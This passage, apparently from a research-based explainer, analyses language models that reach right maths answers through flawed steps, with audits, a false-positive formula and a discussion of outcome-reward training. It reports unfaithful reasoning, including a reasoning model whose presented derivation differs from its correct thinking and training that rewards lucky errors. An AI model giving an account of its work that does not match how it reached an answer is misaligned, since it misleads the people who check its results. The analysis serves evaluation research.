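The model made its last mistake while trying to show that there were no other solutions. It set g(n) = 1, which reduces the equation to f²(n) + 1 = f(n + 1). It then set f(n) = n, but calculated f²(n) as n² instead of n. This gave n² + 1 = n + 1, which the model wrote is not true for all n. That result would rule out the pair the model had just given as a solution, yet the model concluded that the pair was the only solution. The conclusion contradicts the false line, so it can't have followed from it. This makes the mistake more revealing than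 those in the geometric mean problem, where we can only suspect that the model's answer didn't depend on its false lines.

Some solutions have no derivation. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* includes one that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B wrote for an AIME problem about sets. Its seven numbered steps have headings such as "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes". Each step describes what to do without doing it, and no formula appears. The model then gives the right answer, 245.

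The written solution contains no calculation that produces 245. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would be right about once in a thousand tries. Luck is still possible, because the study drew up to 256 solutions per problem, and 256 blind guesses would include a given number about 23% of the time. But the model is unlikely to have guessed blindly, and may instead have recalled the answer or calculated it internally. Mang and colleagues suspect that recall is behind many miracle steps, although they describe their evidence as correlational.

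Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, gave four models the right answer to see whether they would write better reasoning towards it. On 125 word problems from GSM8K, having the answer raised none of their reasoning scores, and no score changed by more than 0.02. All four models did improve on CosmosQA, another of the four datasets. GSM8K is easy for current models, which leaves little room to improve. Still, the result suggests that having the answer doesn't ensure that a model writes sound steps, as we would expect if models can recall answers and write poor steps beside them.

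### Comparing the two lists

*Examining False Positives* sorts errors into four types: jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors. The solution with seven empty steps is its example of a jump. The paper's other three examples come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller model specialized in mathematics.

The example of a logical error is a problem about finding the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic f(x) = ax² + bx + c whose values stay between −1 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The model assumed that f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(½) = −1, found a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and answered 17. It checked that this quadratic satisfies the condition, which shows that 17 is possible, but it never showed that 17 is the maximum.

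The missing part is short. The three values determine the coefficients:

- a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(½), which is at most 8 in size
- b = 4f(½) − 3f(0) − f(1), which is also at most 8 in size
- c = f(0), which is at most 1 in size

So the total can never exceed 17. The written assumption leads directly to the answer, so the text could well be a faithful record of an inspired guess. But it would probably look much the same if the model already knew the answer was 17, or had seen this quadratic in a similar problem.

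In the paper's example of a calculation error, the model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It gave the sum as 3.31758, but the true value is about 3.847. The whole-number part is 3 either way. In the example of a conceptual error, the model had to find the last digit of a tower of powers containing twenty-four 24s, but misread it as a tower of four 24s. The last digit is 6 in both cases, because 24 to any positive even power ends in 6.

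Neither error affects the answer, yet the paper presents both as false positives, so its annotators must have used some judgement in applying the rule that excuses minor errors. Misreading the question is arguably a serious mistake whatever its effect. The wrong decimal is harder to distinguish from the errors the rule was meant to excuse.

*Examining False Positives* classifies errors by what is wrong with a step, while Mang and colleagues mostly classify them by why the answer was still right. A calculation error could therefore fall under outcome irrelevance or numerical coincidence, depending on what happened next. The table applies both lists to the Minerva solutions. The labels in the second column come from the Minerva paper, and the rest are one possible reading.

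| Minerva solution | Minerva's authors | Closest of the six types | Closest of the four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | Minor mistake | Outcome irrelevance | Calculation error |
| Product of sines | Correct, steps unexplained | Unverified assumptions | Logical error |
| Perfect cubes | Wrong method | Numerical coincidence | Conceptual error |
| Cactus plants | Wrong method | Miracle steps or numerical coincidence | Calculation error or jump |
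| 30th number | Minor mistake | Inductive overgeneralization or outcome irrelevance | Possibly excused |
| Marked angle | Diagram problem | Outcome irrelevance | Conceptual error |

Mang and colleagues apply the stricter standard. Their largest type, neglected preconditions, covers omissions that many markers would overlook, such as dividing by x without noting that x is not zero. Neglected preconditions and outcome irrelevance together account for 49 of the 131 cases (37%). Annotators who could excuse minor errors might have passed many of these, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

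Neither list has a type for redundant steps, but Ling and colleagues include them. They distinguish steps that are wrong in themselves from steps that are badly organized because something is missing or superfluous. A superfluous step can be true without showing anything about how the model reached its answer.

### Sound steps and a wrong answer

A model can also take correct steps and still give the wrong answer. In one problem, John is 31 years younger than his father, their ages add up to 53, and the question asks for the father's age. Minerva 8B called John's age x and his father's x + 31, wrote x + 31 + x = 53, and solved this to get x = 11. These steps are all correct, but the model then answered 11, which is John's age, instead of 42, his father's.

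Lewkowycz and colleagues classed this as a misunderstanding of the question, a label they used when the working could be part of a sound solution to a different problem. Final-answer grading gives the response no credit, even though its reasoning is better than in any of the false positives above.

The wrong answer is also modest evidence that the model took its answer from its written steps. It gave 11, the last number it had calculated, and it would have been less likely to write 11 if it had worked out 42 internally. However, it could still have misread the question at the start and reached 11 internally as well as in its steps.

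A slip in the last step can have the same effect. In another problem from the Polish exam, the first term of an arithmetic sequence is −1 and the fourth is 8, and the task is to find the sum of the first 100 terms. Minerva 62B correctly found that the terms increase by 3, that the nth term is 3n − 4, and that the sum is 150 × 101 − 400. It then answered 15,150, which is 150 × 101 without the 400 subtracted. The right answer is 14,750. Since the wrong answer is the value of part of the preceding expression, it again suggests that the model was working from the steps it had written.

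Slips of this kind were already common in 2022, when Wei and colleagues found that nearly half of the wrong LaMDA answers they read had almost correct steps.

A grading program can reject a right answer because of how the model wrote it. Minerva's program searched for a fixed sentence announcing the final answer, removed units and formatting, and compared the rest with the reference answer. The 62B model scored 26.5% on MATH when the program compared only strings of characters, and 27.6% when it also used the algebra library to recognize equivalent expressions. The simpler program had therefore marked right answers wrong on about 55 of the 5,000 problems.

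Even with the library, the program could mark a solution wrong when both its steps and its answer were correct, because it rejected any answer if the library needed more than five seconds to simplify an expression. These errors lower the measured score and false positives raise it, so the score can be close to the true rate of sound solutions even when some individual solutions are graded incorrectly.

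## How often it happens in later models, and why hard problems make it worse

Minerva's false positive rate rose from under 5% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest, and two later audits of newer models found a similar rise. The rate would rise even if the written steps stayed equally faithful, because models solve fewer hard problems soundly. The rise by itself therefore doesn't show that steps become less faithful as problems get harder.

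### Fewer sound solutions, the same luck

Suppose a model solves a problem soundly with probability p. Otherwise its attempt is flawed, and a flawed attempt still reaches the right answer with probability g. The total probability of a right answer is p + (1 − p)g, and only the second part comes from flawed attempts. So

false positive rate = (1 − p)g / (p + (1 − p)g)

The table shows what happens in 1,000 attempts if g is always 3%.

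| p | Sound solutions | False positives | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 30% | 300 | 21 | 7% |
| 6% | 60 | 28 | 32% |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 75% |

When p falls from 60% to 6%, the number of false positives slightly more than doubles, but the number of sound solutions falls by 90%. The rates would be the same whether all the flawed attempts were faithful records of mistakes or all were unfaithful.

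Repeated sampling makes the effect stronger. If a model can't solve a problem soundly at all (p = 0) and g is only 0.5%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But in 256 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.995²⁵⁶, or 72%. If one appears, pass@256 counts the problem as solved, even though every right answer is a false positive.

The formula is exact, but g varies with the question, the model and what readers count as a flaw. It is higher for a multiple-choice question, for example, than for one whose answer is a long expression. The only way to find out how g varies is to audit real solutions.

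### Step-by-step marking on four benchmarks

The largest of these audits is *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They collected solutions from twelve openly available models in the Qwen and Llama families and recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to mark the first wrong step in each solution or record that there was none. Half the solutions from each benchmark had the right final answer.

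| Benchmark | Right answers read | With a wrong step | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad level) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

These samples are much larger than Minerva's, and chance can't explain the differences. The 95% interval for MATH runs from about 15% to 23%, and for Omni-MATH from 47% to 56%.

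Harder problems also need longer solutions, which have more steps that could be wrong, but the extra length explains little of the rise. GSM8K solutions had about five steps on average and Omni-MATH solutions about eight. If every step had the same chance of being wrong on both benchmarks, a rate of 3.5% over five steps would rise to only about 6% over eight.

The rate on MATH is more than twice Minerva's 8%, even though the models are newer and generally better at MATH. If g were constant, the formula would give better models a lower rate. Stricter marking is a likely reason for the difference. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing condition or justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity, while Minerva's readers excused unexplained steps.

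The labeling procedure may even have made the rates too low. Three people read each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added up to two more readers until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three readers agreed. Two readers who both thought a solution was unsound still counted as disagreeing if they named different first wrong steps. On Omni-MATH, the first three readers agreed on 80% of the solutions that ended up marked correct, but on only 48% of those marked wrong. The rule therefore probably removed more flawed solutions than sound ones.

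Every model had higher false-positive rates on harder problems, but no model had a notably higher rate than the others, which fits the formula less well. If g were constant, weaker models should have had a larger share of false positives among their right answers. The sample may be too small to show this difference, since the 500 right answers on each of the harder benchmarks were split among twelve models, or about 40 per model. Alternatively, stronger models may have a higher g because they are better at finding answers they can't derive properly.

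### The same luck at different accuracies

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* mainly covers six models, three general Llama models and three Qwen2.5-Math models. The test problems were 100 from MATH-500, all 90 from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2024, and 100 from Omni-MATH. For most comparisons, a separate model scored up to 256 solutions per problem and picked the best, a method called best-of-N. Annotators then read the chosen solutions that had correct final answers. They still accepted a solution if it contained a mistake that the model later corrected.

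For the largest Qwen model, the false positive rate rose with benchmark difficulty and was highest on Omni-MATH. False positives were longer than right answers overall, by 63% on MATH, 20% on AIME and 45% on Omni-MATH. But they were shorter on Omni-MATH than on AIME, even though Omni-MATH had the higher rate, which again suggests that length is not the main cause.

On AIME, the general models had higher rates of right answers from wrong steps than the mathematical ones. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. A model's size is therefore a poor predictor of whether the reasoning behind its right answers is sound.

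The published figures for three other runs on AIME allow a rough estimate of g. The first two runs use small Qwen models, one of them trained with an outcome reward. The third uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking at length before it presents a solution. Its solutions came from a weighted vote over 64 samples, and the Qwen models' solutions came from best-of-256. The counts for the Qwen models are inferred from percentages. The last column estimates g by dividing the number of false positives by the number of problems without a sound solution.

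| Model | Right answers out of 90 | False positives | False positive rate | Estimated g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 25 | 4 | 16% | 4 of 69, or 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero (outcome reward) | 27 | 7 | 26% | 7 of 70, or 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 69 | 2 | 3% | 2 of 23, or 9% |

The false positive rate varies from 3% to 26%, while the estimates of g stay between 6% and 10%. The reasoning model's low rate could therefore come mainly from its larger number of sound solutions, and its flawed attempts may have been just as likely to end in the right answer as those of the small models. But the counts are tiny. Two in 23 is compatible with a true value between 1% and 28%, and the difference of three false positives between the small models is too small to attribute to training.

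The figure for the reasoning model also has a problem because the annotators judged only the solution the model presented after its thinking, and many of these solutions left out so much detail that the reasoning was hard to verify. In both false positives, the model's thinking was correct but it then presented a different, faulty derivation, so the error was in its account of its work.

### Problems that only repeated sampling solves

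Sampling more solutions did not remove false positives. In *Examining False Positives*, accuracy measured by final answers stayed above accuracy measured by readers at every number of samples. Pass@N had a much higher false positive rate than best-of-N, and it lost much of its apparent advantage when the annotators removed the false positives. We would expect this from the formula, because the additional problems that pass@N counts as solved are those where right answers are rare and p is often close to zero.

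Mang and colleagues found a larger gap with their outcome-trained 4-billion-parameter model. They sampled 1,024 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. About 58% of the problems had at least one right answer, but only 27% had a solution that also passed a check of its reasoning. So for more than half of the problems that counted as solved, no solution passed the check. The share with a sound solution levelled off at around 64 samples, while the share with a right answer kept growing.

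Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the solutions. Its judgements agreed well with those of human experts, with an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But with 1,024 samples, even rare checking errors can matter, because wrongly passing a single solution is enough to count a problem as soundly solved. Such errors would make the 27% figure too high, though the strict list of flaws could make it too low.

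### Can models find the flaws?

Audits would be much easier if a model could read the solutions. *Examining False Positives* tests this on 453 solutions that people had already marked. The score is again F1, which combines the share of flagged solutions that are false positives with the share of false positives that the model flags. The openly available models did poorly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did not reach a satisfactory score either. Plots of the solving models' internal activity also failed to separate out the false positives, which were scattered among both the right and the wrong solutions, slightly closer to the wrong ones.

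Zheng and colleagues asked models to find the first wrong step, which is a harder task. They compared general models with process reward models, which other researchers had trained to score individual steps. The process reward models often failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and general models did better when asked to criticize each step. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, did best.

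Human labels still help with this task. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a model trained on automatically generated step labels scored very low on ProcessBench. The best overall result came from a model trained with much more supervision of individual steps.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.90 in Mang and colleagues' study is more encouraging, but it is not directly comparable because they used different solutions and their prompt described the six types of flaw.

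### Questions chosen because a small model failed on them

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading 2025 models on 32 questions from their work with the 4-billion-parameter model. That model had attempted each question 32 times and reached the right answer at least once, but every right answer was a false positive.

| Model | Right answers out of 32 | False positives | False positive rate | Estimated g |
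|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% | 4 of 7, or 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% | 8 of 13, or 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% | 11 of 17, or 65% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% | 12 of 19, or 63% |

These are not the models' general false positive rates. Mang and colleagues left out every question the small model had solved soundly, which made the set harder. They also left out every question it had never answered correctly, so each remaining question had at least one faulty route to the right answer. This selection favoured a low p and a high g, which both raise the false positive rate.

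The last column, which assumes one solution per question, supports this reading. For all four models, about 60% of unsound attempts still ended in the right answer, compared with 6% to 10% in the AIME runs. Stricter marking may explain some of the difference. Because g hardly varies between the four models, their different false positive rates mostly reflect how many questions they solved soundly, which was 25 for GPT-5 and 13 for o4-mini. The similarity in g could be partly luck, since it is calculated from as few as seven unsound attempts.

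The test shows that strong models can give right answers with flawed reasoning on questions where a weak model did the same. Mang and colleagues conclude that greater size and more training data had not solved the problem by themselves. That is fair, but the test can't show how common such questions are.

### Answers that are easier to find than to prove

Questions about inequalities often have an answer that is much easier to find than to prove. In one example, a, b and c can be any real numbers, and the task is to find the greatest lower bound of

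√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²)

Setting all three numbers to ½ gives 3√2/2, the right answer. But one set of values can't prove that no other set gives a smaller result, which requires a further inequality.

The example comes from the training problems of IneqMath, a benchmark of such questions introduced in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad wrote 200 new problems for its test set. Each problem asks for a constant or for the correct relation between two expressions, such as ≥. One automatic judge checks the final answer, and four others check for generalization from a few examples, logical gaps, approximate numbers where exact ones are needed, and arithmetic mistakes. A solution passes only if all five judges accept it.

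| Model | Right final answer | Also passed the step judges | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

o3 has the lowest final-answer score of these four models, but the most solutions that passed every judge. Its low answer score may be partly due to the limit of 10,000 tokens per solution in this comparison. With more tokens, o3 reached about 31% on the full test, while o1 stayed at 8%.

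Random answers were right only 8.5% of the time, so blind guessing can't explain the gap. Across all 29 models in the study, the judges found logical gaps in 85% of solutions and unjustified generalization from examples in 60%. The models probably found many of the right answers by trying convenient values or assuming that the extreme case was symmetrical.

Larger models got more answers right, but the share of their solutions that were fully accepted rose much less. In the formula, greater size mainly raised g. A model can therefore improve its benchmark score on such questions without getting much better at justifying its answers.

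The reliability of these rates depends on the judges. Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels and found an average F1 of 0.93. The arithmetic judge was the weakest, matching the human labels in 71% of cases, but it rejected few solutions. A solution fails if any judge rejects it, so false alarms add up across judges.

The steps are also held to the standard of a proof. The prompt asked for rigorous steps, but someone who only wants the constant may be satisfied with a good guess and a few checks. If the model wrote down how it actually reached such a guess, its steps would be faithful, even though they would be unsound as a proof.

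### Proofs marked by people

In a proof, the conclusion is usually given in the question, so a model gets no credit for merely reaching it. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full written proofs. Such models were already doing well on AIME, where only the answer counts. On USAMO, the best model released before the competition scored just under 5%.

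A year later, the results were very different. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that researchers at ETH Zurich and the INSAIT institute in Sofia run to test new models on recent mathematics. The table includes MathArena's USAMO 2026 results and a test with false statements.

| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements not "proved" |
|---|---|---|---|
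| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The rise from under 5% to 98% is far too large to be explained by a different set of problems. Strong models can now write sound proofs of some very difficult results, but final-answer scores are a poor guide to which models can. Claude Opus 4.6 was four points behind GPT-5.4 on final answers but 48 points behind on proofs. The proof scores come from just six problems, and the MathArena team uses them to track general progress, not to rank models.

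Three models graded the USAMO proofs first, and people then reviewed every solution. GPT-5.4 was the best automatic grader, and its scores were within one point of the final ones for the three models whose proofs *Beyond Benchmarks* compares in detail. The other two graders scored too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude's proofs 66.1% and Claude gave its own 58.9%, but their final score was 47.0%. Because the reviewers were checking existing grades, they may have agreed with them more readily than people grading from scratch would have.

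For the test in the last column, the team altered claims from recent papers to make them false and asked the models to prove them. Any proof of a false claim must contain a wrong step, so a judge only has to determine whether the model presented a proof. GPT-5.4 avoided presenting one on only 38% of the 87 statements, although it had scored 95% on the Olympiad. These failures show that a model able to write sound proofs may still write an unsound one when the question assumes a false conclusion. They are not false positives, because there is no right answer to reach.

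### Proofs checked by a program

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a program checks every inference. If a step doesn't follow, the program rejects the proof, even if the conclusion is right. MathArena's hardest test uses 41 statements from recent research papers. Models could run Lean code, search its libraries and save partial results, but the best two completed only 17% of the proofs.

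Some of the statements in this test rest on mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean, and a single proof may need thousands of lines. A low score therefore does not mean that the models' ordinary proofs are usually wrong. The team expects scores to improve as the models and Lean develop.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original claim. MathArena therefore has an expert inspect each translation into Lean and uses another program to stop models from changing the statement's meaning through tricks of syntax. Lean also checks only the finished proof. A model may write pages of false starts before it produces a version that Lean accepts, and the accepted proof doesn't show how they contributed.

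### What near-perfect scores imply

GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 editions of both AIME and HMMT, another high-school competition. Scores like these limit how many false positives there can be. If a is the share of right answers, the wrong answers are the flawed attempts that missed, so 1 − a = (1 − p)(1 − g). Substituting this into the first formula gives

false positive rate = (1 − a)/a × g/(1 − g)

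With a = 97%, the rate would be 0.3% if g were 10%, as in one of the AIME runs, and about 5% if g were 60%, as on Mang and colleagues' selected questions. It would reach 28% only if 90% of flawed attempts ended in the right answer, which could happen if the model often recalled answers or if readers counted every small omission as a flaw. Recall is less likely with new competitions, which is one reason MathArena uses them.

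The limit is much looser on harder questions. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of MathArena's research questions correctly, which the platform graded by final answer alone. The same two values of g, 10% and 60%, would give false positive rates of 4% and 52%.

None of these audits measures g for a 2026 model on ordinary final-answer questions. The newest model with a published count here is GPT-5, which was tested on 32 questions chosen for their difficulty. The audits of reasoning models also don't show how often the thinking is unsound when the presented solution is correct, which is the reverse of the two AIME cases. MathArena publishes nearly all of its model outputs, so researchers could start by reading a random sample of GPT-5.5's right answers.

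## What training on answers or on steps does to the reasoning

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps gets the same credit as a sound one. Training with this reward may still make sound reasoning more common, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Researchers disagree about how much the steps improve this way, and some have tried rewarding the steps themselves.

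### False positives under an outcome reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, set out a simplified version of GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training:

1. The model samples a group of solutions to one question.
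2. A program compares each final answer with the reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters so that solutions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable.

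Here are the results for the five solutions to the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10, where the average reward is 0.4:

| Solution | Steps | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five pairs of 11 make 55 | 1 | +1.22 |
| B | Five pairs of 12 make 55 | 1 | +1.22 |
| C | A running total with one slip | 0 | −0.82 |
| D | A correct running total that stops too early | 0 | −0.82 |
| E | Ten numbers with an average of 5 | 0 | −0.82 |

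The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the algorithm multiplies the whole sum by a single advantage. Every token in B therefore gets the same weight in the update as every token in A, including those in the false pairs. The correct additions in C and D become less probable. Other algorithms distribute credit among the tokens differently, but B still gets the same reward as A.

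Filtering solutions by their answers to make training data has a similar effect. If 1,000 attempts at hard problems include 60 sound solutions and 28 false positives, as in the earlier example, the filter keeps 88 solutions, and the share with sound reasoning rises from 6% to 68%. The other 32% are false positives, and checking the answers again can't remove them. A model trained to imitate this data will learn from their flawed steps too.

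In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per problem, trained the model on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. When they started from a model that had seen only a few worked examples, they did not reuse solutions from earlier rounds, because those contained many wrong steps that they didn't want the model to imitate.

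### Comparing the two kinds of feedback

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether feedback on steps gave better results than feedback on answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K word problems. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. They also trained reward models, which score solutions so that a program can choose among several samples. One reward model learned from final answers, and another learned from human judgements of individual steps.

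Human raters then read 200 right answers from each version and marked the first major mistake. The lower figure in each range counts only mistakes that both raters found, and the upper figure counts mistakes that either found.

| Training | How the program chose a solution | Wrong final answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions filtered by answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
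| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Solutions filtered by answer | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |

The two training methods gave similar final-answer accuracy, but the model that learned from human solutions reached fewer right answers through flawed reasoning. The ranges overlap a good deal, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Filtering by answer took far less human work, since people had to supply only a numerical answer for each problem.

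One false positive from the answer-filtered model concerns a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day and 6 × 2 = 12 masks in two days, which is the right answer, but it also wrote the nonsensical statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The text could be a badly worded but faithful record of the calculation, so a higher rate of flawed steps need not mean an equal loss of faithfulness.

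The reward model trained on answers agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but agreed only 77% of the time with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a wrong step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used its scores to select solutions for further training, the false positive rate fell to 5.5%, even though the training used no step labels. They warned that these results might not hold on other kinds of problems. Answer labels are usually accurate for the steps on GSM8K, because wrong steps there seldom lead to right answers, but they would be less accurate on Olympiad problems, where false positives are much more common.

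### Whether rewarding answers improves the steps

Wen and colleagues argue that an outcome reward improves the steps. They were responding to Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that a model trained with an outcome reward beats its base model (the same model before this training) on single attempts, but that the base model overtakes it when both get many attempts, as measured by pass@k. Yue and colleagues inferred that the base model can already produce all the correct reasoning, and that training only makes this reasoning easier to sample while somewhat reducing variety.

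Wen and colleagues reply that pass@k gives the base model credit for false positives. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of the K solutions has both a right answer and correct reasoning. They also offer a theorem to explain why the reasoning should improve. Let p be the probability that the model's reasoning is correct, α the probability that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. For a large group of solutions with a standard deviation of σ in their rewards, the average advantages are:

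- correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes correct reasoning steadily more likely.

The second average covers all flawed attempts, most of which fail. With p = 6%, α = 100% and β = 3%, flawed attempts have an average advantage of about −0.2, but each false positive has an advantage of about +3.2, the same as a sound solution. If one round of training doubles the probability of every rewarded solution, the 60 sound solutions in 1,000 attempts become 120 and the 28 false positives become 56. Correct reasoning is then twice as common, as the theorem predicts, but the false positive rate is still 32%.

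That rate will fall only if training reinforces sound methods more than flawed ones. This could happen over many questions, because a sound method gives right answers more reliably than a lucky mistake. But Minerva's false rule for adding arcsines would earn a reward on every problem of the same form. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a mistaken habit happens to give right answers, and that training may then reinforce the habit.

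The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained with an outcome reward. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, reading each solution three times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead under CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 samples. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and another competition set, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. Training brought no improvement on the science problems collected for Minerva, perhaps because it had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

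One of the base model's solutions shows what the stricter metric removes. The problem asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The model counted suitable colourings by the number of blue corners:

| Blue corners | Model's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 |
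| 4 | 46 | 22 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

The first two errors together make the total 24 too small, and the third makes it 24 too large. The model justified the last count by excluding 24 colourings, "one for each rotation", although an octagon has only eight rotations. It may have recalled the answer and chosen numbers to fit, but the errors could also have cancelled by chance in one of many samples.

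Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves and measured how the share of right answers with correct reasoning changed. It rose from the first training steps, so the false positive rate was falling, which is better evidence for their view than the theorem. However, after 180 training steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, while a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws. On harder questions, too, accuracy rose faster than the quality of the reasoning behind right answers.

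These results depend on a small model's judgments of the solutions. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand, and having it read each solution three times should remove some errors. But it may make the same mistake each time, and even rare mistakes matter with 1,024 samples. The trained model's lead also doesn't show that the base model can't solve the remaining problems with sound reasoning, because its sound solutions may be too rare to appear in 1,024 attempts. Outcome reward probably made sound reasoning more common in this model, but the experiment can't establish whether it created reasoning the base model could never produce.

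### Training on traces from other problems

A model can also benefit from writing steps unrelated to its problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The steps were traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, which list each square it considers and that square's estimated distance from the goal. Because the traces follow exact rules, a program could check every operation.

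Some models learned from the correct trace for each maze. Others learned from swapped data, which paired each maze and its correct path with a trace from a different maze. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding correct paths. The table gives results on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on, either mazes without loops or cave-like mazes with open areas.

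| Mazes | Traces in training | Right paths before GRPO | Valid traces among them | Right paths after GRPO | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Cave-like | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained without traces on the loop-free mazes found only 10% of the paths, so writing a trace helped even when its content was irrelevant. The models with swapped traces cannot have found their paths by following the search they wrote down, because that search didn't fit the maze. The extra tokens may have given them more computation, or learning to produce the traces may have developed some ability that they also used to find paths. As Valmeekam and colleagues increased the proportion of swapped traces, accuracy fell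 and then rose again. They suggest that the consistency of the traces mattered more than their meaning.

The third row of the table is a problem for the optimistic view of outcome reward. The share of all attempts with both a right path and a valid trace fell from 46% (81.1% of 56.2%) to 39% after GRPO. A trace counts as valid only if it leads to the path the model gives, so α was 100%. Among attempts without a valid trace, the share with a right path, β, rose from about 20% to 82%. Wen and colleagues expected β to fall during training and correct reasoning to become more common, but the opposite happened. Their theorem covers only the training questions and an idealized update, so this result does not refute it, but it shows that the theorem poorly predicts what training does in practice. On the loop-free mazes, nearly all traces remained valid.

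The experiment is limited evidence about mathematics. A single illegal operation in a trace of thousands of tokens made the whole trace invalid, a stricter standard than most markers would apply to a written solution. The models had also learned only mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from training an existing 8-billion-parameter language model on the same task, but a maze trace is still very different from an argument in words. The swapped models show that steps can improve answers without describing how the model finds them, but not that this usually happens when a model solves an algebra problem.

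In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model solutions that opened with a mistake and rewarded it for reaching the right answer anyway. On 100 new problems with flawed openings, it solved 24%, compared with 19% for a model trained without flawed openings. That gap is smaller than its standard error of about six percentage points. The reward was also the same whether the model openly corrected the mistake or ignored it and still gave the right answer. Ignoring the mistake leaves a false step before a right answer, so this training could produce more false positives.

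### Step labels that depend on later attempts

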